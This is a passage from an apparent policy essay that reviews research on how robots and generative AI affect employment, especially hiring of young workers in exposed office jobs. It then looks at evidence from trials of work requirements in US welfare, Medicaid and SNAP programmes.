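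Brown, in *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, puts the total national loss from robots at about 400,000 jobs, or roughly 0.3 per cent of American employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no similar losses from computers, other machinery or overall productivity growth. Brown also reports their forecast that if robots spread very quickly, adding 5.25 per thousand workers by 2025, the employment rate would fall by another percentage point. Robots spread much more slowly, and the United States had only about two and a half per thousand workers in 2023.

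Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied nearly the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. Germany uses far more robots per worker than the United States, yet they found no effect on total employment. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, while service firms added about 2.0. Both figures are imprecise, and either could be due to chance by the stricter of their two methods for calculating margins of error. Even the pessimistic end of the margin for total employment is a loss of two to four jobs per robot, depending on the method, which is less than the six lost in American commuting zones.

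| | Countries and years | What it compares | Effect on jobs | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graetz and Michaels | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | Industries | No significant change in total hours | Higher |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | United States, 1990–2007 | Commuting zones | About 6 fewer per robot locally, 3.3 nationally | Lower |
| Dauth and colleagues | Germany, 1994–2014 | Regions | No significant change in total, fewer in factories and more in services | No significant change on average |

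### Why the robot studies disagree

Differences in method explain part of the disagreement. Graetz and Michaels compared industries, so their results hardly change when a shop closes because a nearby factory laid off its customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local areas in the United States, so their results include such closures. But Dauth and colleagues also included them and found no overall job loss in Germany, so the two countries must also differ.

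One difference between countries is exports. Dauth and colleagues found that the new service jobs in Germany came mainly from robots in car plants, and German carmakers sell much of their output abroad. *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* offers a similar explanation for several countries. Where universities, firms and public agencies are good at turning new technology into products, robots help companies win export markets and may increase hours of work. In other countries, companies use robots more to replace people.

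An export boom helps workers in one country partly at the expense of workers in another, so it may be hard for all countries to repeat Germany's experience at once. Brown describes a study of French manufacturers by Acemoglu and co-authors, who found that firms that bought robots became more productive and profitable, while employment in their industries fell. As in Nieswandt's shoe factory example, owners expanded at the expense of rivals. Autor and Salomons also cite a study of robots across the European Union by Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler (2018), who found job losses like those in the United States, but no fall in wages.

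Dauth and colleagues compared German regions with more and fewer union members and found that robots cut manufacturing employment about three times as much where unions were weaker. In both groups, workers who already had jobs in industries exposed to robots became more likely to stay at their original plant, and this effect was twice as large where unions were strong. Regions with strong unions may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that unions caused the difference.

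Automation made German manufacturing workers more likely to stay at their plant, and three-quarters of this increase came from people who changed occupation there. Employers cut back mainly by hiring fewer young people, which accounts for over half of the fall in manufacturing jobs. In the regions with more automation, more young people went to university instead of taking apprenticeships, and more started work in services, so some may have ended up better off. Business services such as computing, security and cleaning provided most of the new jobs. A few of these may be former factory jobs, since German firms have contracted out more of this work.

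### Industries that grew and then shrank

Averages across industries hide very different histories. In the three industries Bessen studied, textiles, steel and cars, employment grew for decades and then levelled off or fell. In the nineteenth century, machines eliminated about 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of American weavers rose.

Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker calculated in *Reallocation and Technology* (2015) that American steelmakers cut about 400,000 jobs between 1962 and 2005, three-quarters of their workforce, although they shipped about as much steel in 2005 as in 1962.

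Autor and Salomons give average yearly changes for similar industries in their 19 countries. Compounded from 1970 to 2007, they come to roughly the following:

| Industry | TFP | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Textiles, clothing and leather | 2.2 times as high | −77% |
| Metals and metal products | 1.9 times as high | −28% |
| Cars and other transport equipment | 2.4 times as high | −4% |

Productivity grew fastest in transport equipment, which lost almost no work, so productivity growth alone is a poor predictor of how many jobs an industry will lose. Imports also explain some of the lost work in the table, especially in clothing.

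Over the same years, hours in health and social work nearly tripled, and hours in computing, research and other business services grew more than fivefold. Most people who might once have worked in a mill, or their children, therefore found other work.

### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller studied where new kinds of work come from in *New Frontiers* (2024). The US Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles people write on census forms, so that its staff can sort them into occupations. Autor and his co-authors compared successive editions to find the titles the Bureau had added. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000, for example, and "wind turbine technician" in 2010. From this comparison, they estimated that about six in ten American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had appeared since 1940.

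This does not mean that 60 per cent of workers would have been unemployed without new work, because some new titles describe a more specialised version of an old job, and many people in new jobs would have found old ones. The link between new titles and inventions is better evidence that new work offsets automation. Autor and his co-authors compared the text of patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks and output. They counted an invention as automation if it performs a worker's tasks, as a letter-sorting machine does, and as augmentation if it improves or extends what the occupation produces. Augmentation led to new titles and more demand for workers in an occupation, while automation reduced both.

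Autor and his co-authors found that automation reduced demand for workers more strongly after 1980 than before, while the boost from augmentation did not grow. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that new tasks made up for only about half of displacement after 1987. Autor and his co-authors also found that much of the new work between 1940 and 1980 was in factory and office jobs with middling pay, but much less of it has been since.

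The record of earlier automation is weak evidence about the next wave. Welding robots cannot do accounting, but generative AI can do part of the accounting, programming and clerical work that employed many of the people whom robots displaced or would have displaced. If it also does much of the new work it creates, we can infer little from past adjustment about how many jobs there will be.

### What happened to the workers who lost their jobs

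A steady employment rate can hide heavy losses for particular people. *Answering the Call of Automation* (James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, 2024) studies the telephone company AT&T, which installed mechanical switches in over half of the American network between 1920 and 1940. The switches eliminated most of the work of connecting calls by hand, which had been a common job for young women. Young women who entered the labour market later were as likely to have a job as those before them, because secretarial and service work grew. But ten years on, women who had already been operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

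In Germany, by contrast, the burden fell on new entrants rather than on people who already had jobs, though some of the latter lost too. Dauth and colleagues followed 720,562 manufacturing workers for twenty years and compared those in industries with many new robots (the 75th percentile) with those in industries with few (the 25th). Their total earnings differed by about 9 per cent of one year's pay, which could easily be chance. Machine operators, however, lost about 41 per cent of a year's pay, or roughly 2 per cent of their earnings in each of the twenty years. Workers who stayed at their original plant tended to gain, while those who had to leave typically took a pay cut and did not easily recover.

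Studies of mass layoffs have found much larger losses. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, followed people in Pennsylvania who had been at the same firm for at least six years and lost their jobs when it ran into trouble. Years later, they still earned about 25 per cent less than they would have otherwise. Many had skills that only their old employer valued, or had earned more there than any other firm would pay, so finding another job quickly did not restore their income.

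These losses are much larger when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) that men who lost a long-held job in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the rest of their careers if national unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. A wave of automation that displaced many people at once would probably push losses towards the higher figure, because those people would be competing for the same vacancies.

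Layoffs have many causes, and automation usually affects workers more gradually than layoffs do. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2023), by James Bessen, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and Wiljan van den Berge, uses Dutch records of what firms spent on automation. Over the five years after a firm made a large investment in automation, its existing workers lost roughly a tenth of one year's pay on average, mainly because some left and spent time without work. Older workers and those who had been at the firm longest lost the most, and state benefits made up only part of the loss.

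## Employment data since the spread of generative AI

Generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request, reached the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists now have nearly four years of employment data from the period since. None of the main studies has found a large fall in the total number of jobs. Young people are having more trouble getting a first office job, and the dispute is mostly about how much of that trouble AI has caused.

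### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which processes payroll for other firms. The main sample includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the records throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026.

They sorted occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or is already used for. Their main score comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who split each occupation into tasks and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate whether a language model could halve the time each task takes. A task counts in full if a chatbot alone is enough, and half if special software is also needed. If a clerk has ten equally important tasks, and a chatbot alone could halve the time for four of them and would need special software for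 another four, the clerk's score is 0.6.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which is slower growth but not widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations have no comparable gap.

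The number of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell because firms hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more. The rate at which young workers left these jobs fell at least as much as it did in less exposed jobs. Starting pay and base pay also hardly differed between the two groups, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a lot of the pay in some exposed jobs.

Exposure scores don't distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. The data separate conversations where the user hands over a whole task from those where the user and the AI work on it together. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation above average in how much users hand over had about 10 per cent lower growth in young people's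 employment. Working together with the AI was not associated with lower growth for young people, and it was associated with slightly faster growth for workers in their forties.

Other researchers include the usage data in the exposure score itself. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) defines "observed exposure", which counts the tasks that AI could do in theory and that people already use it for at work, giving more weight to automated use. The choice of score seems not to matter much, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives and with each found a fall of 10 to 13 per cent in the employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

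### How much of the gap AI explains

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures do not establish the cause of the pattern. They tested several rival explanations by holding other features of occupations constant. The table shows employment growth among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms in the records since 2018. Margins of error are at the 95 per cent confidence level.

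| What the comparison holds constant | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | ±10 |
| All three | −8 | ±11 |

Controlling for education changes the estimate by far the most. Graduates do most of the highly exposed work, but they make up no more than 35 per cent of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. If the pandemic damaged young people's education, employers might have become warier of new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. In that case −9 is the better estimate, and it is compatible with no effect. But AI may be especially good at the textbook knowledge that degrees certify. Holding education constant would then remove part of the effect of AI, and −18 would be closer to the truth. The payroll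 data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, because the most sensitive occupations are ones like construction, where AI exposure is low. Higher rates were an obvious alternative explanation, since the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising them in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much higher borrowing costs hurt software firms. However, the gap kept widening for years after rates had peaked.

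*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares workers within one firm in the same month, which removes the influence of anything that affects the whole firm. On that comparison the decline became significant only in 2024, so something other than AI probably caused part of the earlier fall. The later start arguably fits AI better as a cause, since few firms relied on it in 2023. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the August revision, reports that after improvements to the data the within-firm estimates point the same way but now depend more on the exact method.

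The end of the pandemic hiring boom is a more serious alternative explanation for the decline. Office jobs held up well in 2020 while restaurants and shops closed, and firms then hired heavily. Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and has fallen by about 30 points since. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the boom. Relative employment was back at its 2018 and 2019 level in late 2022 but then fell another 17 points, which a return to normal would not explain. However, Morgan Frank and colleagues (2026) found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, so some of the 17 points may reflect an older trend.

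Among the possible explanations, researchers disagree most about remote work. According to an Associated Press report, *Young and unemployed?* (2026), a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded that remote work had made firms reluctant to hire inexperienced people, and that this was the key driver of higher unemployment among recent graduates. The reasoning is that beginners learn by sitting near people who know the job. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026), using online career profiles and job advertisements, also found that much of the link between AI exposure and hiring disappears once they allow for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this method as closely as they could to payroll records, the link remained. The two causes are hard to tell apart because they affect largely the same jobs. Only two of the occupations that people can do from home are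 in the fifth least exposed to AI.

Immigration could widen the gap by raising employment in the comparison group. Many recent immigrants work in building, cleaning and care, where AI exposure is low, so the large arrivals of 2022 to 2024 may have had this effect. The controls in the table do not cover this. Immigration has since dropped steeply, which should have narrowed the gap, but the gap grew from 15 to 19 per cent.

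Immigration also affects the national surveys that economists use to check the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, employment of young workers from 2022 to 2024 grew only 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. The payroll gap over the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources are close in professional, information and financial services (−21 and −23 points). They differ in education, health and public administration, where young employment in the most exposed jobs grew much faster than in the least exposed in the survey but slightly slower in the payroll data. Part of the discrepancy arises because the Census Bureau changed how it counted migrants for 2024, which gave some respondents more weight. Without weights, the survey gap is 4.7 points. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm,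 and a young programmer they turn down may find work at a smaller firm outside the sample. The 19 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the whole country.

### Finding a job takes longer

Government surveys are too small to follow 23-year-old programmers month by month, but they can follow people in and out of unemployment. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving jobs any faster.

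Unemployment rises when people take longer to find jobs, even if employers dismiss no more workers than before. If 1 per cent of workers lose a job each month and the average search lasts three months, about 3 per cent are unemployed at any time. If the search lasts four months, the figure is about 4 per cent.

Some of the people affected never appear in unemployment statistics. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2026) found that young workers' employment fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into work from outside the labour force, as students do when they graduate. They called the effect on total unemployment so far "slight".

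AI exposure also leaves a large part of the slowdown unexplained. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, found that job finding fell most among people with stable work histories, and fell further in highly exposed occupations. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), a companion brief for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, attributes roughly half of the fall since mid-2023 to people in less exposed occupations. Slower job finding in those occupations is evidence of a sluggish economy rather than of AI.

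There is one hint of rising layoffs, and it comes from California. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks unemployment insurance claims in the state, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this work as suggestive evidence that layoffs are higher among workers with degrees who are exposed to AI. California has unusually many technology firms, so it may be an exception, or other places may later show the same pattern.

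### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If AI were making it harder for beginners to find work, the effect should be clearest among recent college graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Their unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher in those months, when a new class looks for work, than in the rest of the year, so the fair comparison is with earlier summers. Fairlie and Wu found no jump in the rate, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree.

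Fairlie and Wu also calculated an unemployment rate that includes people who say they want a job but are not searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This rate is almost two percentage points higher than the official one, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment was linked to remote work.

A null result from a household survey does not rule out a modest effect. The survey probably includes only a thousand or so recent graduates a month, and a rough calculation suggests it could miss a one-percentage-point rise in their unemployment rate. It would almost certainly have detected the surge that some business leaders had predicted for the class of 2026.

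The results differ considerably when researchers separate graduates by subject. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the Census Bureau, reports that among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This is compatible with Fairlie and Wu's result. Computer science graduates who take jobs in shops or stay on for master's degrees do not raise the unemployment rate, and graduates with less exposed majors dilute the average. The fall in earnings is therefore probably the more informative figure, though the paper's comparison has many of the same problems as the payroll study, since exposed majors also lead to jobs in industries that over-hired in 2021.

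### Missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies job advertisements and careers, and a group called RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that continued growth would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual total of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

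The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Fifteen years of steady growth make that reasonable, but the workforce was growing faster then, and baby boomers have been retiring since. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes, and their method doesn't separate these from AI. They also found that the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, and had hardly changed elsewhere.

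Even if AI caused the whole shortfall and none of the 1.5 million people found other work, it would have lowered the American employment rate by about half a percentage point. That is a lot of people, but far fewer than step 2 of the argument implies.

### Evidence from firms and from other countries

All the studies so far compare occupations or graduates in the United States. Another approach is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, although the adopters may have been growing anyway.

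Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, studied foreign affiliates of multinational companies, because a parent company that adopts AI tends to spread it to its subsidiaries for reasons that presumably have little to do with conditions in any one subsidiary's country. They used 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, and inferred adoption from advertisements for jobs that involve generative AI. Juniors' share of the workforce fell in affiliates of AI-adopting companies, relative to similar affiliates of other companies, mainly because the affiliates took on more senior staff rather than because they had fewer juniors. For example, an office that goes from 40 juniors and 60 seniors to 40 juniors and 70 seniors cuts its junior share from 40 to 36 per cent. Total employment in the affiliates seems to have grown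 modestly.

This is the most encouraging of the recent studies, and it is hard to reconcile fully with the American payroll data, where the number of young workers in exposed jobs fell. American firms may use AI more extensively, or other pressures on American office jobs may explain part of the decline. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that researchers have found similar declines in hiring of exposed young workers in Britain, so the pattern is not limited to the United States.

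The best-known evidence of no effect comes from a Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots were already common, and many employers encouraged their use. Yet they found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, which helps explain why so little changed.

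The Danish data are excellent, but the surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, before AI could carry out long tasks by itself. A study of people who already have jobs also provides little evidence about people no firm hired.

Smith (2026) reports in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that two-thirds of firms in a Texas survey were using AI in May 2026, up from 40 per cent two years earlier. But Yale University's Budget Lab found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment in an analysis dated 14 October 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had not clearly changed in response to AI either.

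### Why most of these results are compatible

A large employment gap between two groups does not have to mean fewer jobs overall. Suppose a town has 100 young people working in offices and 100 in shops and hospitals. The offices hire ten fewer, and those ten go to work in shops and hospitals instead. Offices now employ 90 and shops and hospitals 110, so office employment is 18 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group. The town still has 200 young people at work, but each person who moved counts as a loss in one group and a gain in the other.

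In the payroll data, less exposed jobs took in some of the young people whom offices did not hire, but not enough for young employment to keep pace with that of older workers. Occupations exposed to AI employed 57 per cent of young workers in November 2022. Young employment in those occupations then fell by 11 per cent, which reduced total young employment by about 6 per cent. Growth in less exposed jobs added back about 4 per cent. Total young employment therefore fell by 2 per cent, while employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11 per cent.

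The same arithmetic can hide a loss of jobs. If offices and shops both shrink from 100 jobs to 90, the gap between them is zero even though a tenth of the jobs have gone. Comparisons between occupations therefore cannot show whether AI raises or lowers total employment. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, makes this point about firms that replaced labour with AI and saved at least 95 per cent of the cost. Demand for people who set up and maintain AI systems might grow faster than firms shed other work. In the simple version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, a saving that large would raise the total wage bill.

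Hiring slows before layoffs rise because employers find it easier to shrink by not replacing people who leave. Suppose 40 of every 100 young workers leave each year, as people in their first jobs often do, and employers normally replace them all. If employers replace only 36, the group shrinks by 4 per cent in a year with no layoffs. If only ten of every 100 older workers leave each year, the same 10 per cent cut in hiring shrinks their employment by just 1 per cent. Some of the contrast between young and experienced workers would therefore appear even if AI affected demand for both equally, so steady employment among experienced workers is slightly weaker evidence that demand for them has held up.

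The national averages have hardly moved because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and those in exposed occupations less than 6 per cent. The 11 per cent decline in the exposed group's employment comes to about 0.6 per cent of all jobs over three and a half years, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in a survey of the whole economy. Reports of little change in total employment and of a decline among young programmers can therefore both be correct.

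### What would show a fall in total labour demand

The data to late 2026 do not support step 2 of the argument. The employment rate is about where it has been for years, less exposed jobs have grown, and the clearest losses are confined to a small group. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects this to last, predicting that AI will cause a great deal of disruption, often with lower pay for the people it affects, but not persistent mass unemployment on the scale of 2009 to 2013. Any job scarcity linked to AI today is in entry-level office work.

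But it would be a mistake to treat these studies' results as a forecast. Four years is a short time, and we can learn little from the early part, when few firms used AI for much. AI has also improved quickly since the period that several of the studies cover.

The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54, now 80.7 per cent, is the most important figure to watch. Because it is a rate, lower immigration does not reduce it in the way it reduces the monthly count of new jobs. The rate fell by about five percentage points in the recession of 2007 to 2009, when output also fell. A fall of two or three points while output was still growing would be new, and hard to explain except by lower demand for labour.

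Other signs would probably come earlier. An employment gap between exposed and less exposed jobs could appear among experienced workers, as it has among the young. People could also start losing exposed jobs at a higher rate, especially if what Hyman and colleagues see in California spreads to other states. If young employment in the less exposed occupations also stopped growing, young people who could not get office work would have fewer other jobs to turn to, and the 19 per cent gap might even narrow while their prospects got worse.

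A rise in the long-term unemployment rate without a recession would also be a sign of job scarcity. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the rate has been stable since August 2025. However, in most age and education groups, the share of unemployed people who have been looking for work for six months or longer is higher than before the pandemic, and graduates are losing their old advantage.

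## Trials and evaluations of work requirements

In late 2026 the clearest sign of job scarcity is in entry-level office work, so opponents of work conditions cannot yet argue that jobs are scarce in general. But conditions might achieve little even where jobs are plentiful. Researchers have tested this for decades, often by assigning people at random. Many programmes combine job-search help, checks on whether people are searching, and benefit cuts for those who are not. These three measures have quite different effects.

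### The rules in late 2026

The largest new work requirement is in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A 2025 tax and spending law requires states to apply it from 1 January 2027 to adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the expansion of Medicaid. Most states chose to adopt this expansion, which is mainly for people without children at home. Nearly 20 million people had coverage through it in 2025, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026).

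The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026) requires people to work, volunteer or take part in a work programme for 80 hours a month, or study at least half-time. Earning 580 dollars a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, also counts. Pregnant women, parents of children under 14, people with disabilities and several other groups are exempt. If a state cannot confirm that someone meets the rule, it notifies them, and they have 30 days to prove it or lose coverage.

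Nebraska had already started its Medicaid work requirement by June (CMS, 2026). Other states told the federal government they would not be ready in time, and in November it offered them a grace period. States that accept it must still check who meets the requirement, but need not end anyone's coverage for failing it until July 2027 (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). By late November, about a dozen states had said they would use the extra time, while Iowa kept its start date of 1 December. States are spending millions of dollars on software to verify work (Governing, 2026, *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States*). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the requirement.

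The 2025 law also widened the work rule in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. Adults who are fit to work and have no young children can get SNAP for only three months in three years unless they work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Congress extended this rule to people aged 55 to 64 and to those caring for children aged 14 to 17. The number of people on SNAP fell by 14 per cent, from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, which was faster than official forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials attributed to their difficulties in applying the new rules. The law narrowed eligibility in other ways too, so the work rule does not explain the whole fall.

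Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, normally requires claimants whom the government expects to work full time to spend up to 35 hours a week looking for a job. A person who turns down a job offer without good reason can lose the whole standard allowance, the basic part of the payment, for 91 days, or for 182 days if it happens again within a year. Payments for rent and children continue.

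Both American rules have exceptions for places with few jobs. A state may excuse people from the Medicaid rule in counties where unemployment is at least 8 per cent or at least 1.5 times the national average. At November's national rate of 4.0 per cent, the second threshold would be 6 per cent. The SNAP exception is now narrower, and in most states applies only where unemployment is above 10 per cent. Congress accepts, then, that a work test makes less sense where jobs are scarce. But the exceptions depend on where people live, not on their occupation, so they would not help if AI closed off one kind of work across the country.

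### The American experiments of the 1990s

The best evidence on work programmes for people receiving cash welfare comes from the National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies, which the research organisation MDRC ran for the US government. Between 1991 and 1994, seven places randomly assigned more than 40,000 single parents, mostly mothers, to either a compulsory programme or a control group. Researchers followed both groups for five years.

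Some of the eleven programmes pushed people to find a job quickly, usually through a "job club" that taught them how to find openings and handle interviews. Others began with basic education or training, in the hope of better jobs later. People who did not take part risked having their welfare payments cut.

| Programmes | Extra quarters in work over five years | Extra earnings over five years |
|---|---|---|
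| Portland (job search, with short courses for some) | 1.6 | about $5,000 |
| Three other job-first programmes | 0.7 to 1.1 | $1,500 to $2,500 |
| Five education-first programmes, strictly enforced | 0.3 to 0.8 | $800 to $2,000 |
| Two education-first programmes, weakly enforced | No significant gain | No significant gain |

Even Portland's gain was modest, at about 1,000 dollars a year, although the programme there lengthened people's time in work by 21 per cent. Most programmes raised employment and earnings in the middle years, but by the end of the fifth year the effect was statistically insignificant for most, while employment in the control groups had grown steadily. Between 66 and 88 per cent of control group members worked at some point in the five years without any programme, so the programmes mainly got people into work sooner.

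The effect on welfare lasted longer. People in the programmes spent two to six fewer months on cash welfare over the five years, and most programmes cut total payments by at least 10 per cent. But their incomes were about the same as the control group's, because lost benefits cancelled out the extra earnings. Two programmes left people with clearly lower incomes. These results reflect help and compulsion together, and the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. The two programmes with weak enforcement also reduced welfare payments, but they did not significantly raise employment.

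### Losing health insurance through paperwork

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to end people's Medicaid coverage for failing a work test. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to report 80 hours of activity a month, at first only through a website. Those who went three months without a satisfactory report lost their coverage for the rest of the calendar year. A federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019.

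Benjamin Sommers of Harvard and colleagues compared this age group with younger and older adults in Arkansas, whom the rule did not cover, and with adults in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas, according to the Commonwealth Fund, which supported the research. They found a fall in Medicaid coverage and no change in employment. Sommers told the American Hospital Association (2019) that people usually lost coverage because the process was confusing or they had not heard of the new rule.

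*The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion using a different national survey. It estimates that the rule raised the share of people without insurance by 4.4 percentage points, and by 7.4 points among people below the poverty line. The estimated effect on employment was a fall of 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. In a two-year follow-up by Sommers's team, *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, people who had lost coverage reported more medical debt and delayed care. Coverage largely recovered after the judge stopped the policy.

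Most people who lost coverage under Arkansas's work requirement had probably not refused to work. Sommers and colleagues estimated that more than 95 per cent of the people the state targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. About one in four people subject to the rule, or 18,000, lost coverage in its first seven months, according to *Pain But No Gain*, a report from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes such rules. The two figures cover slightly different groups, but if both applied to the same 100 people, 25 would have lost coverage and at most 5 would have failed the test, so at least 20 of the 25 would have qualified to keep it.

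A work test can remove far more people who meet it than people who don't, because so many more people meet it. Suppose 95 of 100 people comply, and each has a one-in-ten chance of missing a letter, misreading a form or failing to get proof from an employer. Nine or ten of them would lose their benefits, about twice as many as the five who didn't comply. The risk grows with each check, and the new federal rule requires two a year. Even a 3 per cent risk of error at each check would remove about 11 per cent of qualifying people at least once in two years.

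The federal rule is gentler than Arkansas's in some ways, since people who lose coverage can reapply at any time. But CMS projects that 15 per cent of enrollees will lose coverage, 9 per cent for failing the requirement and 6 per cent because of paperwork, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Work Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, puts the projected loss at 2.3 million people in the 2027 fiscal year and over 3 million in later years. If the same proportions apply, paperwork would account for more than a million of the 3 million.

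### Food aid at the age of fifty

Surveys often miss people who receive benefits, and defenders of work requirements have argued that such flaws hide gains in employment. *Employed in a SNAP?* (Gray, Leive and colleagues, 2021) avoided the problem by linking Virginia's SNAP records to the state's official earnings records. Virginia suspended the SNAP work rule after the 2008 recession and brought it back in October 2013. At that time the rule applied only to people under 50, so the study compared people just under 50 with people just over 50, leaving out anyone who turned 50 during the study. The two groups had behaved alike while the rule was suspended.

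Of every 100 people receiving SNAP when the work requirement returned, 40 were still on the programme eighteen months later. Without the requirement, about 63 would have been. About 28 per cent of the people subject to it had jobs, compared with 27 per cent of those exempt, a difference well within the margin of error. The data rule out an employment gain of more than 3.5 percentage points. Even if the gain were that large, almost seven people would have left SNAP for every extra person in work.

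Gray and colleagues found some sign that people already close to the 80-hour threshold were earning more after 24 months, by roughly 275 to 500 dollars a month. But there was no such effect at 18 months, and the data ended too early to check whether the increase lasted. A few people near the threshold may have worked more, while most of the others were too far from it to respond.

The rule reduced continued participation by 56 per cent among homeless people and 36 per cent among everyone else. The fall was only 12 per cent among people with a record of disability, because many could claim an exemption. Virginia had also made people under the rule renew their benefits more often, but this does not explain the fall in participation, which was about as large among people who faced the same number of renewals on both sides of the age limit. Having to prove 80 hours of work may still have been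 an obstacle.

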